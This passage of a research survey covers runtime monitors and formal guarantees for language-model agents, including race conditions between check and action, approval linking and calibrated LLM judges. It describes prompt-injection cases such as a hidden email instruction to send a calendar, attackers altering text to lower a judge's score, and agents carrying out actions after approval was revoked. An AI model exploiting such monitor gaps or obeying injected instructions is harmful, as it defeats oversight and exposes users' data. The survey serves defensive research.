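In the database case, the model may correctly predict that deleting the test copy is harmless, and the monitor is then right to permit it. The fault lies in the interface, the code that translates the agent's request into a modeled action. Gu and Zhu consider the interface the part most prone to error.

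The designer establishes initial correspondence and safety reflection while writing the model. To keep the agent from acting without the monitor, the designer can run the agent in a sandbox and give only a trusted broker the credentials that the agent's tools need.

A sandbox can't make outside events reach the monitor. Tool results already return through the monitor, and a developer can arrange for human approvals to take effect only through it. But some other service has to report an incident or the completion of a rollout. If a report doesn't match any event the model allows, the monitor stops admitting calls and alerts a human. A late report of a freeze doesn't trigger this response, because the model allows an incident to begin at any time. Gu and Zhu therefore suggest that the monitor query the source of freezes before it admits a release.

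Complete mediation also requires the software that executes calls to enforce the monitor's decisions. *ResidualAuth* (2026) reports two sets of 128 episodes with a Qwen model, with eight unauthorized attempts in each set. All eight took effect when the authorization decision was only advisory, and none did when the software enforced it.

### The gap between check and effect

Step simulation requires that an admitted action and the update to the monitor's record take effect together, with no outside event in between. The monitor must also process proposals and events one at a time, and record an event only after it has happened.

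In the file example, suppose A is approved and selected, and the monitor permits its deletion. Before the file system deletes A, the human approves B instead, which cancels the approval of A. The agent then deletes A, which is no longer approved. The model is accurate, and the monitor's record was correct at the time of the check. But the model represents the deletion as a single step from the state where A is approved, and the real deletion started from a state where B was approved. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race.

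The gap can also cause harm when every agent behaves properly. In an example from *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026), a team has a limit of 10 credits and has spent 9. Two agents each propose to transfer one credit, to different people. Both transfers pass because each is checked against a total of 9, and the team ends up spending 11. If a human has to review a transfer, the gap lasts as long as the review.

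Research on this gap in language agents is recent. In July 2026, the survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* listed only two papers on it.

*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025), the earlier of the two, examined 66 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks by hand. In 56 of them, the agent reads something and a later call relies on it being unchanged. This counts the tasks exposed to the problem, not how often it causes harm. In the messaging tasks, the average gap between two such calls was 1.7 seconds, and merging the calls into one tool cut it to 0.07 seconds. The shorter gap makes an attack harder, but another user can still change the data in that time unless the service locks it.

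The other paper, *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), tested ten agents that operate a web browser on nine constructed pages and five real websites. Every agent failed on at least one kind of page change. In one test, the user asks for a ticket if it costs at most $600. The page shows $500 while the agent plans and $700 when it clicks "buy". Agents that select a button by its identity instead of its screen position often handled layout changes, but this didn't help when a price changed.

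Jiang and colleagues then added a component that watches the page while the agent plans and cancels the action if anything relevant changes. This reduced the gap from seconds to about a tenth of a second. They couldn't close it completely because a browser has no way to freeze a page while an agent decides.

### Moving the check into the write

A database can close the gap by checking a condition and writing the change in one indivisible operation. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured the difference this makes on PostgreSQL, a widely used database. They tested 16 operations, such as deleting a stored file or revoking a role, with another program changing the data at the worst possible moment.

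When the software checked first and wrote afterwards, 45.5% of the decisions led to unsafe writes, exactly as many as with no check. A separate check therefore gives no protection against a change that comes after it. The percentage does not estimate how often this happens in practice, because it depends on the test's mix of changes, and the other program always made its change between the check and the write.

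Three kinds of check performed as part of the write allowed no unsafe writes under the conditions the designers had declared. They differed in how often they blocked an action because of a harmless change.

| The write goes ahead only if | Harmless changes that led to a block | Decisions that ended in safe completion |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the whole system has changed | 100% | 29.0% |
| The affected record has not changed | 80% | 38.1% |
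| The action's safety conditions still hold | 0% | 74.4% |

Checking the safety conditions themselves is clearly best here, and it took a median of only 0.19 milliseconds. This closes the timing gap but can't catch hazards that the designers left out of the conditions, and the check missed all five of those.

The second kind of check compares version numbers, and it failed when the expected number came from the language model. Across three small models, 4.9% of decisions in that setup led to unsafe writes. In 43.7% of its proposals, one of the models, Phi-4-mini, wrote a different number from the one it had received, and sometimes that number matched the new, unsafe version. When the software used its own recorded number, no unsafe writes occurred. A monitor should therefore never take its record of the state from the agent's proposal.

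### Approvals and data held by different services

For many actions, one service holds the approval and another holds the data. Revoking an approval doesn't change the version of the file it covers, so a version check still passes. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (2026) concludes that the guarantee covers only what the target service itself checks. If the service can't check the approval as part of the write, the monitor should refuse irreversible actions.

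*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes a way to link the two services. The approval service issues a short-lived, single-use reservation for one exact action. The target service uses up the reservation in the same operation that makes the change. *AID-Guard* (2026) also accepts services that can't share a transaction, if they keep a permanent record of each request and return the same result if the request is repeated. It excludes services that offer neither.

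Checking each fact separately can let through a change that has no valid approval, even when the checks run at the moment of the write. Suppose a human approves a change to version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket moves to version 8, and the human approves the change again, then revokes the second approval. The first approval is still valid and the second names the current version, so separate checks for validity and version both pass, even though no valid approval covers the change to version 8. Santos-Grueiro therefore requires a single approval to meet all the conditions, and proves in Lean, a proof checker, that this rules out such combinations if the services issue their statements honestly.

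These faults occur in deployed products. Santos-Grueiro found 17 published security advisories from three agent products. In five, an approval remained usable after the facts behind it had changed, for example after someone rewrote the approved script. In the other 12, the approval had never covered the action the agent carried out, which is also how the four-state file monitor fails. Linking approvals to exact actions may therefore matter more in practice than closing the timing gap.

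Agents can't be relied on to notice a revoked approval themselves. In the same study, models from OpenAI and Anthropic avoided nearly all unauthorized effects when they received a timely notice. Without one, all five models tested usually completed the task with an unauthorized effect, even when they had a tool that would have revealed the revocation. In tests with LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, services that checked the approval as they performed each write refused 28 unauthorized writes that otherwise went through.

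### Containment verification

Gu and Zhu assume step simulation. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proves a similar condition for one part of the real system, the agent framework. This software turns a language model's output into actions.

The proof treats the language model as a procedure that may return any action the framework accepts. It uses Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, to show that the framework follows its policy whichever action the model returns.

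The proof relates an abstract model to a more detailed model of the framework. In both, a step has an action a and produces an event, such as reading a file. A refused action produces an event with no effect. Write s for states of the abstract model, t for states of the framework, e for abstract events and f for framework events. Π is the policy for the abstract model and Π′ the policy for the framework. The framework refines the abstract model if there is a relation R between their states and a relation Q between their events such that:

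1. R links the two initial states.
2. If R links s to t, and action a can take the framework from t to t′ with event f, then a can take the abstract model from s to some s′ with an event e, where R links s′ to t′ and Q links e to f.
3. For each such pair of steps, if the abstract step satisfies Π, the framework's step satisfies Π′.

By the theorem, if every step of the abstract model satisfies Π under every sequence of actions, then every step of the framework satisfies Π′, regardless of what chooses the actions. This is the simulation theorem with a policy on steps instead of a set of bad states.

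Moon and Varshney applied it to PocketFlow, a very small framework, using an interface with four kinds of action. The policy lets the agent read files only inside a workspace folder, call only tools on an approved list, and take only a limited number of steps. Dafny then translates the verified program into the Python code that runs.

For the running program, the guarantee also requires every external effect available to the agent to pass through the framework's typed interface. This condition, called effect exclusivity, is the same as complete mediation of actions. The interface must also be narrow. If one of the permitted actions is "run any shell command", the theorem still holds, but it guarantees almost nothing about what the agent can do.

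Several parts remain that the proof relies on without verifying:

- the policy itself
- the definitions of the relations between the two models
- the match between modeled events and real effects
- Dafny's verifier and its translation into Python
- the short piece of code that passes the language model's actions to the framework

The detailed model also leaves out concurrency and timing, so the proof doesn't cover changes that happen between a check and the action that follows it. For example, after the framework checks the path of a file in the workspace but before it reads the file, another process might replace the file with a link to one outside the workspace.

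Anthropic's Claude models wrote the specification, the models and the proofs, so a specification might merely describe what the code already does. To prevent this, the step that writes the safety property has no access to the code. The pipeline also removes most of the proof, or deliberately inserts a modeling error, and checks that verification then fails.

These checks passed in all four runs, on two agent workflows, but they missed one fault. It occurred in a comparison version in which the language model could read the code. One workflow had important effects for which the specification template had no field, and the language model left the closest field empty. The safety property was therefore true only because it applied to nothing. Dafny accepted the proof, although part of the agent's behavior was unchecked. Moon and Varshney propose an additional test that every safety property applies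 to something the system can do.

### Relative security

PocketFlow's policy covers which files the agent reads and which tools it calls. A policy against leaking private data is harder to write, because a useful agent has to disclose some of it. For instance, an assistant that arranges meetings must tell other people when its user is free.

Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, compares the agent with a reference agent, which removes the need to list the permitted disclosures. Both agents follow the same plan under the same monitor, and a trusted planner fixes that plan before any untrusted content arrives. The only difference is that the reference agent's language model never obeys instructions in untrusted content.

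Two runs leak a pair of secrets if they contain those secrets, the attacker sends the same content in both, and the attacker observes something different in each. The agent is relatively secure if the reference agent, starting from the same memory and trusted inputs, can leak every pair that the agent can. The attacker may send different content to the reference agent than to the agent.

Suppose the assistant's task is to send the user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. If an email contains the hidden instruction "send your calendar", obeying it reveals nothing that a genuine request wouldn't, so the assistant is relatively secure against this attack. If the email instead makes the assistant also send a password reset code, the assistant is not relatively secure, because no email makes the reference agent send that code.

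One of the proof methods is a simulation in which the agent may make requests that the reference agent does not. Let D be a set of requests that the monitor will deny. Each step of the agent must be one of the following:

- an internal step that the reference agent doesn't need to match
- a request in D, made after untrusted content has entered the language model's context, while the reference agent waits
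- a step that the reference agent matches with the same step, possibly after internal steps of its own

The monitor must also deny every request in D from the first untrusted read until a new session clears the language model's context, without changing its own state or giving the attacker anything to observe. Under these conditions, every run of the agent has a matching run of the reference agent with the same secrets, observations and attacker input. The extra requests are harmless for the same reason that a designer can leave an action out of a model if the monitor always blocks it.

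It follows that the agent is relatively secure under any plan if, at the first untrusted read, the monitor permanently revokes every tool that an injected instruction can call. The theorem assumes that each injected instruction causes a single call, that a schedule fixed in advance determines when the language model obeys, and that the attacker can observe the content and order of messages but not their timing.

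Dongol proved or refuted relative security for 25 small example agents. The table gives the results for the main defences.

| Defence | Relatively secure? |
|---|---|
| Revoke the sending tool before the first untrusted read | Yes |
| Revoke it after that read | No |
| Allow one message, which the plan sends before the read | Yes, against injected messages |
| Allow one message, still unused at the read | No |
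| Ask the user to approve the use of a tool | No |
| Ask the user to approve the exact message | Only if the attacker can't observe timing |
| Mark untrusted text so that the language model will ignore it | Only if the language model respects the marks |
| Give untrusted text to a separate language model | No |
| Do the same, and block messages that contain private data | Yes in the basic case, but not if the attacker can observe refused requests or the plan branches on the separate model's answer |

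Approving a tool fails because an injected message can use up the approval before the plan does. After the user approves a reply, but before the plan sends it, the language model obeys the attacker's email and sends private data instead. Approving the exact message prevents this. The proof for that defence also assumes that the language model doesn't follow injected instructions endlessly.

Even a monitor that blocks everything meets the definition, and the definition doesn't cover harm without a leak, such as deleting a file. It also requires a plan fixed in advance, so there is no reference agent for the comparison when the language model chooses each call as it goes, as in the Codex loop that Bolin describes. The theorems rest on seven assumptions about the software that runs the agent, including complete mediation. Dongol wrote the proofs, about 31,600 lines, with the help of Claude Code,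 and the proof checker Isabelle verified all of them.

### The objection to formal world models

Critics of formal verification doubt that anyone can justify the step from a model to the real world. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that the world model in the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues only moves the problem, because someone must still show that the model matches reality closely enough and that the verification is sound. He would rather researchers worked directly on threat modeling, which means identifying what could go wrong.

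Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of formal rules, and that even with such rules it would be very hard to get accurate enough data about the initial conditions. In terms of the transfer theorem, he doubts that anyone could establish step simulation or initial correspondence for the physical world.

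One commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that designers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can build systems that are easy to verify. Another commenter strongly favors building software this way but still finds the proposals Dickson criticizes "wildly unrealistic".

Work on agent monitors makes a more modest claim, limited to a narrow software boundary. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) claims only authorization security, which means that the agent can't carry out actions the policy forbids. It doesn't claim overall safety, which would mean preventing all harmful outcomes. In its design, the language model chooses from a finite list of actions, and a trusted adapter turns each permitted action into a real tool call. An ordinary program applies the policy, so a proof about that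 program doesn't require a theory of biology.

This reply is convincing for rules about facts that the software controls, such as whether a tool is on the approved list or whether an approval has already been used. It is weaker for rules that depend on facts outside the software, such as which database is the production one or whether an incident has frozen releases. Hatfield-Dodds's question then applies on a smaller scale, since the adapter, for example, could be wrong about the database. But engineers can inspect the table that matches tool calls to databases, whereas nobody can yet inspect a complete model of human biology. The conditions of the transfer theorem can also guide the threat modeling he recommends, because each one corresponds to a specific way the monitor could fail.

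The narrower claim leaves out the large class of harms that an agent causes through permitted actions. Bhattarai and Vu give the example of a user who is allowed to send email and sends something harmful. Gu and Zhu exclude secrets hidden in the arguments of a permitted call, recipients an attacker has chosen, and human approval of a malicious file. Moon and Varshney exclude deception, manipulation, and faults in the operating system and hardware.

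Because of these exclusions, the release agent can publish a patch with a hidden backdoor even if all four transfer conditions hold, provided that the tests pass and a human approves it. Catching the backdoor requires judging the patch's content. Gu and Zhu leave that to tests, human review and a separate validator, which their proof doesn't cover.

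## Misread states and changed environments

Gu and Zhu's theorem requires the monitor's record to match the real state throughout a run. Software can keep some parts of that record exactly, such as the amount already spent, but other parts need judgement. For example, whether a message contains personal data depends on what the words mean, and a monitor will sometimes judge this wrongly even if its model of what follows is perfect. A correct record can also go out of date when the environment changes. In both cases, the monitor gives the right answer for the recorded state, which differs from the real one.

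### Predicates that need judgement

In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Shawn Ray uses the example of an assistant that sends emails and money under three policies:

- never email personal data to a recipient who is not on the approved list
- never transfer more than a fixed amount to one recipient in a day
- send nothing after the user revokes access

Ordinary software can check the spending limit and the revocation exactly, but the policy on personal data needs a judge, usually a language model, to read the message and score the risk.

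When predicates are exact, Ray determines which policies a gate can enforce without letting a violation through or interfering with a compliant run. These policies are the safety properties for which the gate's memory and predicates are enough to determine whether the run so far is acceptable. The gate enforces them by blocking any action that would make the run unacceptable.

"Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" is not such a policy. When the agent proposes a payment, nothing yet shows whether a confirmation will come. Blocking the payment may interfere with a compliant run, while allowing it risks an irreversible payment that is never confirmed. Software that held the payment back until the confirmation arrived could enforce the policy, but a gate must allow or block it immediately.

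More expressive rules are also harder to check. If rules can use two counters that go up and down and can be tested for zero, no program can always determine whether a set of rules would ever block anything. Ray shows that a program can always determine this for a restricted language in which counters only go up and rules compare them with fixed numbers. This language can still express spending limits and revocation.

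### Misses and false blocks

When a predicate needs a judge, the gate blocks an action if the judge's score reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces missed violations but blocks more harmless actions. For any permitted miss rate, the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics gives the lowest false-block rate possible with the available information. More information can lower that limit, but only if the judge uses it well.

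Small miss rates add up over a run. Suppose a share q of the agent's actions are violations and the judge misses each one independently with probability β. The probability of at least one missed violation in H actions is then

1 − (1 − qβ)ᴴ.

With β = 0.05, q = 0.1 and 20 actions, this is about 0.10. If an attacker makes every action a violation, it rises to 0.64.

A designer can choose the threshold by calibration. The judge scores n actions that are known violations, and the designer sets the threshold at the k-th lowest score, where

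k = ⌊(n + 1)δ/H⌋

and δ is the permitted probability that a run contains a missed violation. If a new violation resembles the collected ones, its score is equally likely to take any rank among all n + 1. It therefore falls below the threshold with probability at most k/(n + 1), which is no more than δ/H. Over H actions, the total is at most δ. This is an average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can give a worse threshold.

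If k is 0, the gate has to block everything. With δ = 0.05 and 20 actions per run, the designer needs at least 399 known violations to avoid this. Calibrating on whole runs removes the division by H but requires runs that resemble future ones.

### A test of 23 judges

Ray tested 23 language models as judges on 132 instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on tool-using agents. The instructions included 97 ordinary user tasks and 35 goals that an attacker tries to make the agent pursue. The probability that a judge scored a random attack goal above a random user task ranged from 0.66 to 0.86, where 0.5 is chance. Larger models were not consistently better.

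Ray then calibrated each judge on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half. For a target miss rate of 5%, all 23 gates blocked everything, because half of the 35 attack goals was too small a sample to support any other threshold. For a target of 10%, Google's Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of the attack goals but blocked 78% of the user tasks. For a target of 20%, Gemma missed 13.8%, but the upper confidence limit was 26.4%, so Ray could not confirm that it met the target.

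These figures probably understate how well a judge could do in a deployed agent. The judges received bare instructions, without the tool call or anything that happened before it. Some of the attack goals look like ordinary requests and are violations only because they didn't come from the user.

A further test varied only the source of the instruction. Ray built 123 pairs in which the tool call and the instruction were identical, but the instruction came from the user in one version and from untrusted tool output in the other. A judge that receives only the call can't distinguish them. When the judges also received the source, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorized version the higher score in 116 pairs. A version with 3 billion parameters did so in only 15 and gave equal scores in the other 108, so it mostly failed to use the added information.

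### Inputs altered by an attacker

Calibration assumes that future violations resemble the collected ones. An attacker who can write text that the judge reads can break this assumption by making a harmful action look harmless. The text changes the judge's score without changing the action or its effects.

Let η be the most that the attacker can raise the miss rate per action. Ray proves that the bound on the risk per run then rises from δ to δ + Hη. With δ = 0.05, H = 20 actions and η = 0.01, it rises to 0.25. The designer could compensate by calibrating to a miss rate of δ/H − η, but this works only if η is below δ/H, which is 0.0025 here.

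The designer also needs a proven upper limit on η, which Ray lists as an open problem. Testing attacks gives only a lower limit, since an untested attack may work better. In Ray's experiment, one fixed alteration to the text raised the miss rate of most of the judges tested. A calibrated threshold therefore does not defend against an attacker who can influence what the judge reads. The spending limit is unaffected, because software computes it from the transfers themselves. This is a good reason to use exact predicates, such as whether a recipient is on the approved list, wherever possible.

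### Blocking changes what the agent proposes next

Ray shows that a designer can't always predict a gate's performance by applying it to recorded runs of an agent that had no gate, because those records may not contain the necessary information.

Suppose two agents each make two proposals. For both agents, the first is harmful with probability 0.1, and the second is always harmless if the first isn't blocked. The judge gives every proposal the same score, so a gate that must prevent all harm has to block the first. After a refusal, the cautious agent makes only harmless proposals, while the persistent agent makes a harmful proposal with probability 0.5. The gate can therefore allow the cautious agent's second proposal but must block the persistent agent's. On average, it blocks 0.9 harmless proposals by the cautious agent and 1.4 by the persistent one. Because the agents behave identically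 without a gate, no amount of data from ungated runs would reveal this difference.

A bound that holds for every controller, such as Baheri and Wei's, already covers agents that react to refusals. The problem affects predictions of how often a gate will interfere, and predictions of risk based on how an agent usually behaves.

If the designer has a finite model that includes the agent's reactions, they can find the best gate by solving a linear program. In Ray's two-step example, with risk limited to 5%, the best gate that uses only the current score and the step number blocks an average of 0.86 harmless proposals per run. The average falls to 0.55 for the best gate that also uses a record of what it has blocked.

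Ray also tested a Qwen2.5 agent on AgentDojo tasks whose data contained hidden instructions. The agent ran 949 times without a gate and 949 times with each of two gates. The gates used Qwen2.5 models as judges, which were the same size as the agent's model or smaller.

| Gate | Tool calls blocked | Successful attacks | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 (4.7%) | 25.4% |
| Judge with 3 billion parameters, low threshold | 78% | 4 (0.4%) | 18.0% |
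| Judge with 7 billion parameters, higher threshold | 12% | 30 (3.2%) | 24.3% |

The stricter gate prevented most attacks by blocking most tool calls. On the office tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a gate, it blocked 85% of calls and reduced task completion from 26.4% to 16.3%. The lighter gate's effect on attacks was not statistically significant across the whole benchmark. Because the gates differ in both judge and threshold, the comparison doesn't show that the smaller judge is better.

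In a separate experiment, Ray ran the same 389 combinations of task and attack with and without each gate. With the stricter gate, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 succeeded only with it. For the lighter gate, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray attributes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate to the agent taking a different route after a refusal. Chance may explain some of these successes, because when Ray repeated the runs without a gate, the number of successful attacks fell from 45 to 38.

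### Acting on uncertain observations

A judge's score for one message is a single unreliable observation. A monitor can often do better by combining a series of observations with its model of how the state changes. The standard tool for this is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It adds to an ordinary Markov decision process the probability Z(o | s) of receiving observation o in state s. The monitor keeps a belief, which is a probability for each state. After an action u and an observation o, the new belief in s′ is proportional to

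Z(o | s′) Σₛ P(s′ | s, u) b(s),

where b is the old belief.

The designer has to estimate Z from examples with known true states. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) replaces each estimated probability with an exact binomial confidence interval. Many beliefs are then consistent with the same observations, and the paper's shield keeps a set that contains all of them. For each state, the shield starts with a list of the actions that would be permitted if that state were known. It permits an action only if every belief in the set gives a total probability of at least β to the states whose lists include that action.

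Their numerical example can stand for a monitor that has to work out from a message whether a human has approved a deletion. Before the message, the probability of an approval is between 0.4 and 0.6. A message like this one arrives with probability 0.7 to 0.9 if there is an approval and 0.2 to 0.4 if there isn't. The lowest probability of an approval after the message is

(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.54,

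and the highest, from the opposite ends of the intervals, is about 0.87. The shield uses the lowest value, so it permits the deletion if β is 0.5 and blocks it if β is 0.6.

The exact set of beliefs quickly becomes too complicated to compute, so Scarbro and Mangal use linear programming to compute a simpler set that contains it. The extra beliefs can make the shield block actions unnecessarily, but they can't make it permit an action that the exact set would rule out.

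### A guarantee that shrinks with every step

The shield's guarantee has two parts. With probability at least λ over the examples, all the intervals contain the true probabilities. If they do, the system stays safe for H steps with probability at least

(βγ)ᴴ,

where γ is the lowest probability that an action on the list for the true state keeps the system safe for one more step. At each step, the chosen action is on that list with probability at least β, and it then keeps the system safe with probability at least γ. Multiplying over H steps gives the bound. The argument also requires the list to be empty once the system has left the safe states. Otherwise, part of the probability β could come from states in which the harm has already happened.

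Even if the listed actions are perfectly safe, so that γ = 1, the bound falls quickly.

| β | 10 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.006 | 0.0000002 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.74 |

A 90% guarantee over 300 tool calls would require a β of about 0.9996, which a monitor that relies on a fallible judge at every step is unlikely to reach. The bound is more useful if only a few of the agent's actions depend on uncertain predicates, since a step on which the state is certain and the action is safe doesn't lower the guarantee.

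Scarbro and Mangal tested the shield in simulation, with 200 runs per setting. In one task, a taxiing aircraft has to follow the centre line of a runway using a camera. In another, a robot has to avoid obstacles on a grid with 50 states but only three possible observations. A run counts as stuck if the shield blocks every action. The table gives the results at each shield's lowest-failure setting, with perception probabilities drawn at random from the intervals.

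| Shield | Aircraft: failed / stuck / safe | Robot: failed / stuck / safe |
|---|---|---|
| Set of beliefs | 25.5% / 21.5% / 53% | 5.5% / 80.5% / 14% |
| Single belief from point estimates | 35.5% / 15.5% / 49% | 16% / 52.5% / 31.5% |
| Latest observation only | 8.5% / 91.5% / 0% | 1% / 99% / 0% |
| Possible states without probabilities | 9% / 91% / 0% | 1% / 99% / 0% |

Keeping a set of beliefs led to fewer failures than keeping a single belief, but more runs got stuck. The two shields that ignored past observations or probabilities had fewer failures only because they blocked almost everything. Failures remained common in the aircraft task even with the full method, because the camera often can't distinguish positions that need different corrections. At this setting, the guarantee for the aircraft was only 12%, while 74.5% of runs had no failure.

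On a pole-balancing task, where each observation nearly identifies the state, all the shields that the researchers could run did about equally well. The full method was too slow for this task, which has 82 states, and for a refuelling task with 344. In the aircraft task, it took 83 milliseconds per decision, compared with about 9 microseconds for a single belief. An extra 83 milliseconds per tool call would barely slow a language agent, so the number of states is the greater obstacle.

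A stuck run is also less serious for many software agents than for an aircraft, because the monitor can ask a human or query another service before it decides. But the method assumes that the designer knows exactly how actions change the state. The intervals account for limited data, but an attacker could change how messages look by more than the intervals cover.

### Checking the model during operation

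The environment may also stop behaving as the model predicts. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) addresses this for software that controls physical equipment. The method takes a model that has been proven safe and derives a condition that each observed step must meet. As long as every step meets it, the safety proof applies to the run so far.

One example is a water tank with level x and capacity m. The controller runs at least once every ε seconds. In each round of the model, it sets a flow f between −1 and (m − x)/ε, and the level then changes at the rate f for a time t of at most ε. Since the inflow in a round can't exceed the remaining space, the tank never overflows in the model.

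A real valve may let in more water than the controller requested. Checking only that x ≤ m would be too late, because the alarm would come after the overflow. Mitsch and Platzer instead check whether the model could have produced the observed change. Write x for the old level and x⁺, f⁺ and t⁺ for the new level, the flow and the elapsed time. The derivation has four steps:

1. State that one round of the model can lead from the old values to the new ones.
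2. Replace the controller's choice with its condition, that some flow F satisfies −1 ≤ F ≤ (m − x)/ε.
3. Solve the equation for the water. After some time T between 0 and ε, the level is x + FT, and it must not have been negative at any point.
4. Set F = f⁺ and T = t⁺, because the observed values must equal the model's.

The unknowns disappear, which leaves a condition that software can evaluate from measurements:

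−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε, x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺, 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε, x ≥ 0 and x⁺ ≥ 0.

The level changes at a constant rate during each round, so if it isn't negative at the start or the end, it isn't negative in between. A theorem prover carries out the derivation, which guards against mistakes such as checking the level only at the end.

Suppose the tank holds 10 litres, the controller runs every second and the level is 8. The controller chooses an inflow of 1.5 litres per second, so the model predicts a level of 9.5 after one second. If the sensor shows 9.9, the tank hasn't overflowed, but the condition fails and the alarm goes off. Without the alarm, the controller could next choose an inflow of 0.1. If the valve again let in 0.4 litres too much, the level would reach 10.4.

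With an exact model, ordinary measurement errors would also cause alarms. The designer can avoid this by adding known sensor errors, clock drift and flow variations to the model and proving safety for the expanded model. Then only unexpected deviations raise an alarm, but the controller has to leave a larger margin. The 2018 paper *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* extends the method to systems whose state the monitor can't fully observe.

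### What a fallback must guarantee

When a ModelPlex check fails, a fallback takes over from the ordinary controller. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) compares this with Simplex, an older design that also switches to a trusted controller. ModelPlex checks the controller's behavior, as Simplex does, but also checks whether the physical system still fits the model.

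The fallback must itself be proven safe, and it must start early enough. Checking the measured level reveals a deviation only after it has happened, when it may already have caused harm. If the controller had chosen an inflow of 2 at a level of 8, the faulty valve would have caused an overflow within a second. Mitsch and Platzer therefore add a check before each action takes effect, which tests whether the system would stay safe until the next round even under the largest deviation the designer allows for. If the flow can be up to 0.5 litres per second too high, this check permits an inflow of at most 1.5 at a level of 8.

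Such a check requires a limit on how far reality can depart from the model. Mitsch and Platzer point out that without that limit, no controller can guarantee safety between measurements, and the fallback can only reduce the damage.

A language agent's usual fallback is to stop and call a human. As in the clean-up example, this is safe only if nothing harmful is already under way. The designer therefore has to show that stopping is safe in the changed environment, where the monitor will use this fallback.

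### Changes that raise no alarm

A monitor for a software agent can check an abstract model in the same way. After each tool call, it checks that the model has a step from the state observed before the call to the state observed after it. Gu and Zhu's monitor already does something similar with reports of outside events, and Jiang and colleagues' browser component does so with changes to a web page.

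Suppose the monitor lists the files after each deletion. If folder A is a junction and deleting it also removes B, the list shows that B is missing. The model doesn't predict this, so the monitor can stop the agent before it deletes anything else, but B is already gone. Unlike a slightly high water level, which gives a warning before any harm, the unexpected deletion is itself the harm. The designer can allow time to undo such deletions by having the tool move files to a folder from which a human can restore them, provided that no other process empties it.

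Probabilities are harder to check because a single result rarely contradicts them. If the modelled probability of a timeout is at most 5%, five or more timeouts in 20 calls would occur by chance at most about 0.3% of the time, so the monitor would have good reason to suspect a change. For rare harms, such evidence can come too late. If the probability of a destructive error rises from 0.001 to 0.01 per call, the monitor may see no sign of the change until an error occurs.

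The check also covers only what the monitor observes. The correctness theorem in the 2014 paper assumes everything outside the monitored variables stays the same. If the monitor in the junction example recorded only whether A still exists, the result would fit the model and the monitor would raise no alarm.

A change in the environment may not alter any value the monitor observes. Suppose a company starts using its test database for real customers but keeps the old name. The agent's calls still succeed, and each result fits the monitor's model of a test database, so the monitor keeps permitting deletions there. It could detect the change only by observing something that depends on how the database is used, such as which services connect to it, and the designer would have had to include that in the model beforehand.

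## Language models as predictors of an action's consequences

A monitor with a fixed list of predicates can't detect that a test database now serves real customers unless its designer planned for that. A language model might infer it from a remark in a ticket or a file. Several teams have therefore built monitors that use a language model as their world model. Given the situation and the proposed action, the model generates a text prediction of what will follow. The monitor then passes the prediction to the agent as advice or uses it to decide whether the action may run. Unlike ProbGuard's Markov chains, these world models don't need abstract states chosen by hand.

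*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents such a monitor for agents that operate a computer through its screen. In its motivating example, an agent needs a different version of Python for a project and changes the system's own copy. The project runs, but system services that rely on the old version break, and the user may have to reinstall the operating system. A monitor that checked only the current step would probably allow this, because the change fixes the immediate problem.

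### How SafePred works

Before the task, a language model turns written safety rules into a structured list of policies and merges duplicates. The list also includes a general policy against drifting from the user's goal. SafePred then handles each proposed action as follows:

1. The world model receives a text description of the screen, the action, the task, the policies, the agent's plan and up to seven recent steps.
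2. It predicts the immediate change on the screen. Separately, it predicts the action's effect on the rest of the task, such as an obstacle or a change that nobody can undo.
3. It lists the policies that these consequences would violate, and a rule converts the list into a risk score.
4. If the score is within a threshold, the action runs. Otherwise the agent receives an explanation, revises its plan and proposes something else, up to a fixed number of attempts.

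Chen and colleagues have SafePred make its long-term prediction as a single judgment because errors would build up if it simulated one step after another. In one test, the agent was about to enter the made-up password "password" to get administrator rights. SafePred predicted that the password could end up in logs or scripts, and the agent stopped and waited for the user to type the real one.

In the main tests, the agent used GPT-4o and the world model was Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. OS-Harm is a benchmark of harmful behavior by computer-using agents, and WASP hides an attacker's instructions in web pages. HarmonyGuard is a monitor that checks the agent's output against policies without predicting consequences.

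| Benchmark | Monitor | Runs that followed the policies | Tasks completed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Harm | None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| OS-Harm | HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 23.0% |
| OS-Harm | SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 34.0% |
| WASP | None | 54.8% | 63.1% | 51.2% |
| WASP | HarmonyGuard | 92.9% | 76.2% | 67.9% |
| WASP | SafePred | 97.6% | 97.6% | 96.4% |

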